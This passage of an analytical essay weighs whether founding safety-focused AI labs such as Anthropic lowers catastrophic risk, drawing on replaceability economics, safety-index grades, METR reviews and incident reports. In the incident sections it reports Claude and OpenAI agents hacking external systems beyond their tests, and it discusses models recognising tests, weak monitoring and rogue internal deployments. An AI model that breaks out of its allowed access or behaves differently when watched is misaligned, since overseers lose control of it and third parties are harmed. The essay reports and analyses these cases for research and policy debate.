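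She can't look up the elasticities either, because economists disagree widely about them even for ordinary occupations. 80,000 Hours cites one study that put the elasticity of nurses' labour supply to a single hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one that revised it down to 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 1, these imply replacement rates from 0.09 to 0.79. A hospital isn't a whole labour market, so the exact rates mean little. But nursing is a large and well-documented profession, and the disagreement is still wide enough to allow almost any conclusion about whether a lab should exist.

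### What happens when oil stays in the ground

Oil is easier to study because it has a world price and decades of production data. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) examine how much emissions fall if somebody pays to close a well, in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*. They call the share of the lost output that other producers replace "leakage" and derive it from the two elasticities with the same formula.

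Prest and colleagues cannot observe leakage directly. If a well in New Mexico closes and a producer on another continent pumps an extra half barrel in response, nothing in the data connects the two events. So they combine ranges of elasticities from earlier research with emissions data on 586 oil and gas fields and run 1.53 million simulations. In their central estimates, closing a well avoids 40 to 50% of the emissions from each barrel it would have produced. Total emissions fall in nearly 99% of the simulations.

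The emissions saved by leaving oil in the ground depend on which producers replace it. A barrel from Canada's oil sands, among the dirtiest sources of oil, causes about 650 kilograms of emissions over its life cycle, measured as carbon dioxide. Leaving it in the ground saves about 350 kilograms (95% range 170 to 520) if the replacement comes from fields around the world in proportion to their output, and about 280 (90 to 460) if it comes from other oil sands. In the second case, the replacement oil is just as dirty, so the saving depends only on how much oil others supply. A saving of 280 out of 650 implies a replacement rate of about 0.57.

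That number gives little support to either side of the argument about labs. Other producers replace more than half of the missing oil, so a campaigner who counts every missing barrel as a barrel saved overstates the saving by more than a factor of two. But more than 40% of the harm does disappear, so the producer is wrong to say that closing the well would achieve nothing.

Replacing a burned barrel of oil always takes another barrel, but an AI research result is still there after somebody has used it, and rivals can copy it. If a lab that would have made a discovery never exists, how long the discovery is delayed matters more than how much of it others would supply. The *k* in the break-even condition, the added danger from speeding up the race, partly measures the value of that delay.

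### The Rocky Hill coal mine

Courts have ruled on the same defence. In 2017 a planning commission in New South Wales refused Gloucester Resources permission to dig a coal mine at Rocky Hill, and the company appealed. The barrister Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7* points out that this was an appeal on the merits, whereas many leading climate cases are judicial reviews. The judge, Brian Preston, therefore had to decide for himself whether the mine should go ahead, not just whether officials had acted lawfully.

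The mine would have emitted about 1.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gases over its life, and its customers would have emitted at least 36 million more by burning the coal. The company's economist, Brian Fisher, argued that refusing permission wouldn't prevent those emissions. He said steelmakers needed coking coal, and if Australia didn't supply it, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. He added that Australian mines met some of the highest environmental standards in the world, so moving production abroad could increase emissions. The argument for a safety-focused AI lab is almost identical.

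The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) rejected the argument that new foreign mines would replace Rocky Hill's coal, largely because the company hadn't shown that they would. Replacement depended on demand, other sources of supply and price differences, and the company had produced no evidence of how these would affect it. India had introduced a coal tax and pollution controls, so it would not necessarily approve a new mine. Preston also relied on a 2017 decision in the United States, in which an appeals court rejected a federal agency's assumption that other mines would replace every tonne of coal from land the agency was about to lease. The appeals court found no support for the assumption in the agency's records and held that it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

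One finding in the judgment is a problem for people who cite it as a defeat for replaceability. Expert witnesses on both sides agreed that existing and already approved Australian mines could meet the demand for coking coal, including coal with Rocky Hill's special properties. Preston accepted this and used it against the company, since it meant that steelmakers didn't need the mine and production was unlikely to move abroad. But it also suggests that equally clean mines might have replaced much of Rocky Hill's coal. Mines that could produce more won't necessarily do so, and the formula gives reason to think that replacement would be incomplete. Still, the finding casts some doubt on Preston's statement that refusal would prevent "a meaningful amount" of emissions.

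The ruling on emissions wasn't decisive either, since Preston wrote that the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community were reason enough to refuse it and that the emissions were a further reason. His reasoning on emissions has still had some influence. According to the *Gloucester Resources case*, a commentary by environmental lawyers, the state's planning commission rejected the large Bylong coal project in September 2019 on similar climate grounds.

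The NSW Land and Environment Court expected the mining company to say who would replace its coal and to give evidence for it, rather than expecting the mine's opponents to show that nobody would. An AI lab held to that standard would have to name the rivals that would take over its research, explain where they would get the staff and computing power, and estimate how long they would need.

### Researchers

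Some people at a lab are much easier to replace than others. If a capable graduate turns down an engineering post, other capable graduates are waiting to take it. In medicine, 80,000 Hours points out that a student who goes to medical school in Britain adds no doctors, because the number of places is nearly fixed, whereas a qualified doctor who stays in the profession probably adds about half a doctor. People with longer training and narrower skills have fewer substitutes.

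Some people think that a few AI researchers had no substitutes. One participant in an online debate about Anthropic argued that breakthroughs at AI labs often came from a few people pursuing a direction that was unpopular until it worked. The participant's example was Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the first GPT model. The participant conceded that someone else might have had the same idea a month later, but thought this unlikely. Another participant, a machine-learning specialist who gave up capabilities research about ten years earlier, was far less certain how much staying away had mattered. The specialist had had several good ideas years early, but might have carried them out badly or spent the time on worse ones. The specialist might also have sped OpenAI up by 2% by asking good questions at its lunch table.

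These are guesses, but Anthropic's founding provides a rough test. When Anthropic announced its first funding round, it listed GPT-3 and the scaling laws among its team's earlier research. Few people would have been harder to replace in 2021. OpenAI lost several of them at once but still released ChatGPT less than two years after Anthropic's founding.

This suggests that researchers are much easier to replace after a discovery than before it, though it doesn't prove that the founders' departure didn't slow OpenAI, since nobody knows how fast it would have moved if they had stayed. Once the scaling laws were public, any well-funded team could act on them. If the founders had given up AI research in 2018, they might have delayed the whole field. By 2021 the ideas that made large models attractive were already public, so if the founders had quit then, the field would have lost only their later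 discoveries.

### Investors' money

Money should be easier to replace than people, since one investor's dollar buys the same chips as another's. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, built a strategy on this. He told Semafor in 2023 that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*).

This strategy works only if the replacement rate for money is high. If no one else would have funded the company, there was no careless investor to displace, and the careful investor has helped to create a competitor. If others would have funded it, the careful investor changes who owns the shares and whom the founders listen to. Tallinn tried to use that influence. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, who had run an AI safety research institute and whom he trusted to represent his worries, rather than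 taking one himself. But the displaced money, like Christiano's displaced worker, goes somewhere else, and in a boom that may well be another AI company.

Tallinn had mixed feelings from the start. He told Semafor that it was great to have a safety-focused lab, but that "this is proliferation". By the time of the interview, he thought the strategy had failed. Anthropic and other labs he had backed had not signed an open letter from an institute he had co-founded, which called for a six-month pause in AI research. (Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions.) Tallinn still considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be doing the work.

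In a later online exchange he defended the investment itself. He wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that without him and Moskovitz, Anthropic would have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better valuation. He thought the founders chose investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy. He acknowledged that having such investors may have helped Anthropic recruit, but he didn't think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined to invest.

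Some evidence about the money counts against him. According to the show notes for 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), an interview with one of the company's founding investors, 21 of 22 venture capitalists turned Anthropic down. An early backer has an incentive to tell that story, and a company needs only a few investors to say yes. But if the figure is even roughly right, the founders could not count on raising money simply by asking. Without Tallinn they would probably still have raised a round, though it might have been later, smaller or on worse terms. In that case, the replacement rate for his money was high but less than one. For any single investor in the tens of billions raised in 2026, it must have been very close to one.

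Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital currency and decision theory, had the chance to invest in Anthropic and declined. Mainly he wanted to avoid signalling approval of its plans and its views on safety, and to stay out of activities that he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that a stake would bias what he thought and said about the company. These reasons had little to do with whether Anthropic would find the money elsewhere. Someone later asked whether he regretted declining, since the investment might have grown 350-fold and paid for a great deal of good. He didn't, partly because he finds it hard to identify people who will reliably do more good than harm with money.

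Dai's reasons are stronger than they first appear, because Tallinn supplied an endorsement as well as money. Anthropic could have raised the money from anyone, but the endorsement was harder to replace because Tallinn was known for funding work on AI risk. It reassured nervous recruits that serious people thought the project was sound. Tallinn agreed that this concern had made him hesitate.

He also has a defence that doesn't depend on influencing the company. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He then has more to spend if AI companies prosper, which is when he thinks the world most needs the spending. He admits that shares he can't sell are useless if the crisis comes soon.

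The two men also discussed whether an investor should consider only their own decision or the decisions of everyone who reasons the same way. If twenty safety-minded investors each conclude that the company will get its money regardless, together they may be the reason that it does. Tallinn conceded that this was a fair criticism of his policy. Dai didn't endorse the criticism, even though it would have vindicated him. He doubted that one person's choice is linked closely enough to other people's for such reasoning to apply, and preferred to rely on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. But the problem can arise without such a link if the investors talk to one another beforehand, as people in a small community of donors often do.

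### Quiet and public exits

A whole lab combines researchers and money, but it is also an enormous customer, and the formula is different for customers. If a lab stops buying chips, their price falls, so other buyers take some of the unsold chips and manufacturers make fewer. The share that other buyers take is *eD* / (*eS* + *eD*), with the elasticity of demand in the numerator. Manufacturers can hardly undo the factories they have built, so in the first year almost every chip would go to someone else, quite possibly a rival lab. Over a decade, losing a customer with $750 billion of computing commitments would probably lead manufacturers to build less. Rivals would therefore take over a lab's computing power quickly, but part of that replacement would fade. Others would take longer to replace its research, but would replace more of it over time.

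It is hard to judge from the gap between labs how much of an absent lab's work others would do. If a rival is six months behind, the leader's absence could delay progress by more than six months, because followers often move fast only after someone has shown them where to go. One participant in the debate about Anthropic gave the example of OpenAI's o1, which showed in 2024 that training AI models to reason at length before answering works very well. Many researchers had been trying similar things half-heartedly, and o1's success led companies to invest heavily in them. The participant guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, the rest of the field would need an extra five to ten years. This implies a much shorter delay if only one of them stopped, since the other two would still be there to show the way.

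All of these estimates assume that a lab's departure doesn't change what anyone else intends to do. This is reasonable if the lab sells its computers, lays off its staff and gives no explanation. Rivals then have cheaper chips, more applicants and one fewer competitor, and they will use at least some of what the lab left behind.

A lab that stopped and said publicly that the work was too dangerous to continue could change what other labs want to do. One critic of Anthropic asked when anyone had last closed a business worth billions on ethical grounds, and argued that doing so over a threat of extinction would alarm employees at other labs, their friends and the wider public. Some of those employees might leave, and governments might legislate. The exit would reduce how much work rivals were willing to supply at any given price, so they would replace less of the absent lab's work. Christiano's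 last step supports the same conclusion. Workers care about more than pay, and each person who refuses a job for moral reasons slightly shifts what the labour force as a whole is willing to do.

The critic's opponent in that debate thought that the other labs would carry on. Neither had much evidence. Preston made the critic's argument about coal when he suggested that developing countries might follow Australia's lead, but he had no evidence that they would. A public exit could also backfire. Observers may decide that the lab was losing anyway and has found a noble excuse, and a company that has left the industry can no longer tell legislators what its newest models do. It seems safe to say only that an exit would be more convincing from a lab making a great deal of money than from one in trouble.

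This makes founding a lab different from staying in business, which defenders of Anthropic rarely mention. If the founders had abstained in 2021, hardly anyone would have noticed, and the market alone would have determined how much of the lab's work others did. Anthropic had only about 40 employees at the time of its second funding round. By late 2026 it was worth around a trillion dollars, and its departure would have been front-page news. So the claim that rivals would have filled the gap may have been a fairly good reason to start the company and a weaker reason to keep it going.

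### Four real absences

Labs have been absent from parts of the market several times, and each case seems at first to show how quickly others step in.

Anthropic had a working chatbot in 2022 and did not release it. Tallinn told Semafor that the company could have launched Claude much earlier but waited to address safety concerns. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers the following March. Anthropic's delay did not keep chatbots from the public for long. If an early Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, the delay may have postponed the commercial rush by some months, but Anthropic lost the chance to be first. The episode shows how soon a rival released a similar product, but not who would have done Anthropic's research, because the company kept training models throughout.

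In early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the limits it placed on military uses of Claude. OpenAI soon announced an agreement to supply its own models for the Pentagon's classified systems. This is the clearest case of replacement of the four, because OpenAI took an opening that Anthropic's refusal had created. It was also about the easiest kind of work to replace, because a single large customer wanted to buy and a rival had already built a suitable product.

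The absence that came closest to a controlled experiment lasted 19 days. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the withdrawal ended on 1 July. Because the government imposed it, Anthropic's own plans and problems can't explain the timing. But customers could still use Anthropic's other models, so the company itself supplied some of the replacement. One of the most obvious substitutes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, was also restricted. OpenAI initially limited its release at the government's request, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026).

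OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October 2026 involved work closer to the kind that matters most to the argument. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explains that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. No rival could have made up for the lost frontier research in those 11 days, since large training runs take months to plan and carry out. OpenAI also kept its staff, chips and investors, so the pause freed none of them for rivals.

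The oil market shows that a short absence can be a very misleading guide to how much others would replace. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz removed about 15% of the world's oil supply. The American oil price rose from an average of $61 a barrel before the war to a peak of $115. *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil* (Kilian and Patel, 2026) finds that American producers barely reacted, with an elasticity of shale oil production of 0.02 in the first month and still effectively zero over the first quarter. If some earlier estimates had been right, shale production would have risen by 26% in March alone.

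A replacement rate for American producers calculated from those months would have been near zero. But wells take time to drill and complete, and Kilian and Patel note that the response tends to grow over longer periods. Prest and colleagues argue that long-run elasticities are the right ones for a permanent closure, and those produce the estimate that other suppliers make up half or more of the loss. In the meantime, traders moved existing oil. American seaborne crude exports rose by 38% between March and April, mostly bound for Asia.

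AI labs probably follow the same pattern. When one withdraws a product, customers can switch within days to models that rivals have already trained, just as Asian refineries bought American crude. That is why the Pentagon could find another supplier so quickly. But the break-even condition depends on frontier research that nobody has done yet, and doing that research in an absent lab's place takes new teams, new data centres and often new ideas. A brief absence can show how easily customers switch and whether rivals have spare capacity, but not whether rivals would expand over the following five years, because they have no reason to build data centres for a gap that will close in three weeks.

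## Whether a safety-focused lab is more careful than its rivals

If rivals would eventually do most of a safety-focused lab's research in its absence, the case for the lab depends on its doing that research less dangerously than they would. People who call a lab "more careful" may mean that its founders worry more about catastrophe, that its staff test models more thoroughly and publish more of what they find, or that its models are less likely to cause a catastrophe.

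The break-even condition includes only the chance of catastrophe, as *qR* − *qL*, the risk from a rival's decisive system minus the risk from the lab's own. Nobody can measure this difference because nobody has built a decisive system yet. People infer it from labs' intentions and practices, but the inference can be wrong. For example, a lab that tests twice as thoroughly as its rival but builds much more capable models may still be running the larger risk.

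A sincere fear of catastrophe is especially weak evidence that a lab is more careful than its rivals. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the first developer to deploy artificial general intelligence takes nearly the whole prize, while a catastrophe would hit everyone. In a simplified version, the first system has a 0.2 chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever deploys it. A developer that goes first has a 0.8 chance of the prize and a 0.2 chance of ruin. A developer that holds back has no chance of the prize and the same 0.2 chance of ruin. Because the risk of ruin is the same either way, each developer prefers to go first, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Founders can therefore sincerely fear the technology, build it anyway and be no safer than anyone else.

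### Grades for safety practices

Practices are easier to compare. The most detailed recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six domains. It also sent all nine a survey, and five answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew about, using absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against one another. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

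| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
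| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six domains, while OpenAI led in risk assessment by less than a letter grade. How much this helps the replaceability argument depends on who would do Anthropic's work in its absence. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is 0.38 points, roughly one step on the grading scale, and the two companies had the same letter grade in the previous edition. Its lead over xAI is two points. Anthropic's existence therefore makes AI development a little more careful if its customers and researchers would mostly have gone to OpenAI and Google, and much more careful if they would have gone to xAI or DeepSeek. Defenders of the company tend to have the worst rivals in mind, but the Pentagon went to OpenAI, whose score was close to Anthropic's.

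Existential safety is the domain most directly relevant to the argument. It covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of the models it uses internally, and its safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ in this domain. Anthropic's overall lead comes from other domains, such as governance and information sharing, which are valuable but don't ensure that a company can control its AI.

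The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also scores companies on whether they answered its survey and whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. These two indicators reward cooperation with campaigners as much as safety. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, co-founded the institute. However, the institute says it picked reviewers without conflicts of interest, and Anthropic's C+ does not suggest favouritism.

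A second rating, from the research nonprofit SaferAI, adds little independent support. It ranks companies by their published safety frameworks, which explain how the companies will manage severe risks. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence in its own assessment of these frameworks, so the two ratings could easily share the same mistakes.

### METR's reviews

For an estimate of the risk itself, outsiders depend mostly on the labs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long argument that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument has several layers:

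- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal from testers.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that runs through everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- If a model did turn out to be badly misaligned, monitoring and other safeguards might still prevent a catastrophe. For the hidden, pervasive kind, Anthropic rates this as only "somewhat likely".

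A layered argument like this can still hold if one layer fails, provided the others don't fail for the same reason. A model skilled at concealment could make several layers fail at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make the results less informative.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, points out that Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low" in the August one. The company also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous chemical and biological requests.

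In October, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the misalignment argument in Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

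That is a problem for the claim that Anthropic is more careful. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough damage, a careless lab with equally capable models would benefit from that limit about as much. The benefit also shrinks with each new generation of models, and Anthropic is spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build new ones. So the review is mildly reassuring about the summer of 2026, but it provides very little evidence about *qL*, which concerns a system powerful enough to be decisive.

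Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it redacted nothing. METR's other reviews of Anthropic are also mixed. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

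METR saw far more of Anthropic's internal evidence for the November review, but readers did not. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers move faster. This is a respectable reason for a company that fears a race, but a less scrupulous company could give the same one. The redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the most important part of the case.

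### Counting incidents

Incidents should be better evidence than grades because they show what models did. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, all during cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

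OpenAI has had similar trouble. *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026) says that both companies have developed agents that ended up hacking external systems. OpenAI's hacked those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By this very crude measure, the safety-focused lab looks no more careful than OpenAI.

The number of incidents a lab reports also depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, it came across the transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A lab that never searched might have reported no incidents at all. A higher count can therefore reflect greater danger or a more thorough search, and anyone comparing labs would need to know how each one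 searched.

The same problem affects the lapses that Anthropic admits in its *Risk Report*. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out several, including a case where unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. These are real failures of care, but Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them, and nobody can say how many similar ones other labs have not disclosed.

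### How the more careful lab can be the more dangerous one

Even if Anthropic is the most careful frontier lab, its risk could be very high, because ranking labs by risk doesn't show how large each lab's risk is. In the earlier invented example, the risk of catastrophe was 20% if a rival built the decisive system and 16% if the lab did. The lab's risk is a fifth lower, but it would still be taking roughly a one-in-six chance with everyone's lives.

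The experts who graded the companies evidently saw no contradiction between ranking Anthropic first and criticizing AI companies as a group. David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers who put Anthropic first, called AI companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in remarks published by the Future of Life Institute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly writes that one can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

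Steven Adler, who has co-founded a group that writes safety benchmarks for AI developers, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. They could be right even if Anthropic is the most careful lab, because a lab's chance of causing a catastrophe also depends on how likely it is to build the decisive system. Suppose one lab has a 50% chance of building that system, with a 16% risk of catastrophe if it does, and its nearest rival has a 25% chance, with a 20% risk. The first lab is more careful, but its overall chance of causing a catastrophe is 8%, compared with 5% for the rival.

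A defender can accept Adler's claim on this reading, because the decisive system would otherwise have come from a developer with a 20% risk. The defence then depends again on the replacement rate, and also on how much sooner the system arrived because of the lab's success.

Other critics do attack the company's conduct. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it of recklessness for continuing to develop advanced AI. On the day its shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. Former employees also told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. This is partly because the small community that supplied most of its early staff never had that many members.

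Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center", which doesn't settle the question. Dario Amodei had given a fuller answer in October to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. Calvin had listed things he found hard to reconcile with the company's mission, including deals for $500 billion of computing, heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and a letter to Congress in which it blamed the hacking incidents on the configuration mistake and played down the possibility of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

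Amodei conceded that some of these were mistakes and listed other decisions that he said had improved safety and hurt the business. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos model and refused to sell to companies based in China.

Expensive decisions like these are much better evidence than a mission statement, since a lab that only wanted to look careful could have found cheaper ways to do it. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of the decisions. The list supports the view that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety. It is weaker evidence for a low *qL*, because most of the items concern public policy or misuse by customers, and a lab could do all of them and still lose control of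 its own model.

### A succession of safer labs

Other labs presented themselves as the careful alternative before Anthropic did. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the deal.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk saw Google's ownership of DeepMind as a danger in itself. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman was making the replaceability argument six years before Anthropic was founded. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman proposed a lab that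 would try to build the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". They and several others announced OpenAI that December. The emails became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

OpenAI's founders soon made similar arguments about one another. In 2017 two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, might use AI to become a dictator. They added that it would therefore be a bad idea to give Musk the same opportunity. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018.

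The 2021 split that produced Anthropic followed the same pattern. Former employees told Nolan that the departing group also thought OpenAI's leaders could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology, and some mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei.

In March 2023 Musk signed the open letter asking labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Anthropic declined to sign it. That same month Musk registered a new AI company, xAI. He argued that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be the safest kind, since it would find humans too interesting to destroy. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to build only a safe superintelligence and to shield that work from commercial pressure.

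None of the older labs closed when a supposedly safer one opened, so every founder who set out to replace a careless developer ended up competing with it. Google kept DeepMind, and OpenAI survived the loss of Anthropic's founders. In fourteen years, the number of labs with safety in their founding story grew from one to five. Each new lab added less than a whole lab's worth of work, because it took some staff and investment that the older labs would otherwise have had.

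The institute's grades allow a rough check on these claims. OpenAI, founded as a safer alternative to Google, scores 0.27 points higher than Google DeepMind. Anthropic, founded as a safer alternative to OpenAI, scores 0.38 points higher than OpenAI. xAI, which Musk founded as an alternative to both, got an F, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. Safe Superintelligence wasn't graded. The record is one clear failure and two narrow successes, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had since weakened their earlier promises to pause.

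### The unilateralist's curse

The overall result could be bad even if these founders were not cynical. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several well-meaning people decide independently whether to do something that any one of them could do alone. Their estimates of its value differ because everybody makes mistakes. The pessimists hold back, so the most optimistic person in the group effectively makes the decision.

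Suppose that one more frontier lab would raise the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that ten groups have the skill and money to start it. Each group makes an honest estimate of the effect, and the estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true value, with a standard deviation of one point. A group goes ahead only if it concludes that its lab would reduce the risk, which requires its estimate to be too optimistic by more than one point.

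Each group has about a 16% chance of making an error that large. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%, so the chance that at least one group founds a lab is about 82%. Every group that goes ahead sincerely but mistakenly believes it is reducing the risk, by half a point on average.

The groups' errors aren't independent, because people who fear AI read the same essays and socialise together. Ten groups may amount to only two or three separate judgements. That weakens the effect of having many groups, but it also makes it more likely that everyone has overlooked the same thing. Founders also probably overestimate how careful they are compared with their rivals, because they know their own good intentions intimately and know their rivals largely through the quarrels that made them leave.

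A defender of Anthropic can object that the curse applies to the first lab and not to the third. By 2021 optimists had already founded DeepMind and OpenAI, and declining to start another lab would not have closed them. This is a fair point about starting the race. But a later founder still has to estimate how much safer the new lab would be than the existing ones, and the people who most overestimate that difference are the most likely to go ahead. So even if new labs are somewhat safer on average, they will tend to improve on existing labs by less than their founders expected.

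Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give weight to the judgement of others who could have acted and didn't. A founder could ask why equally qualified people who also worried about AI had declined to start a lab. Their decision is little evidence against starting one if they lacked money or nerve, but if they had looked at the same facts and concluded that another lab would make things worse, the founder has a reason to be less confident.

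### Evidence that could separate the claims

Every lab claims to be the careful one. That claim, even where it is true, is worthless as evidence because a careless lab would make it too. Better evidence would be an observation, made by someone the lab doesn't control, that would come out differently at a careful lab than at a careless one.

Examining several labs in the same way would be a start. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this assessment, which examined the risk of rogue deployments, in which agents operate inside a company without its permission. Repeating such assessments, with equal access to each lab, could eventually replace much of the guesswork about *qR* − *qL*.

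Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, whether or not other companies did the same. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues flatly that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. The social ties are a concern, but METR has published several conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The objection that access can be revoked is harder to dismiss, since a lab would be most tempted to withdraw it when the evaluators found something serious.

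Even evaluators with complete access would not know exactly what to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment benchmarks because it was trained to do well on them. Good behaviour now also may not last. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

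Outsiders could already test how well a lab finds faults in its models. An evaluator could train a hidden flaw into copies of several labs' models, return each copy to its developer, and record which teams found the flaw and how long they took. The idea has some precedent, since Anthropic cites its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial as part of its case that it would notice severe misalignment. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises naturally, and a lab can be good at finding problems but bad at acting on them. Still, every lab would face the same test, and expressing concern about safety would not help a lab pass it.

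## Whether joining speeds up the race or raises its standards

A lab that is more careful than its rivals can still make the world less safe by joining them, if its arrival makes everyone hurry. It can also do good without building the decisive system, if the others copy its safety practices. In the break-even condition, *k* is the danger a lab adds by speeding up the race, and *b* is the danger its influence removes from rivals' systems. Theory helps more with *k* than with *b*, and much of the evidence about *b* comes from the history of one document, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

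### How an extra competitor changes the risk

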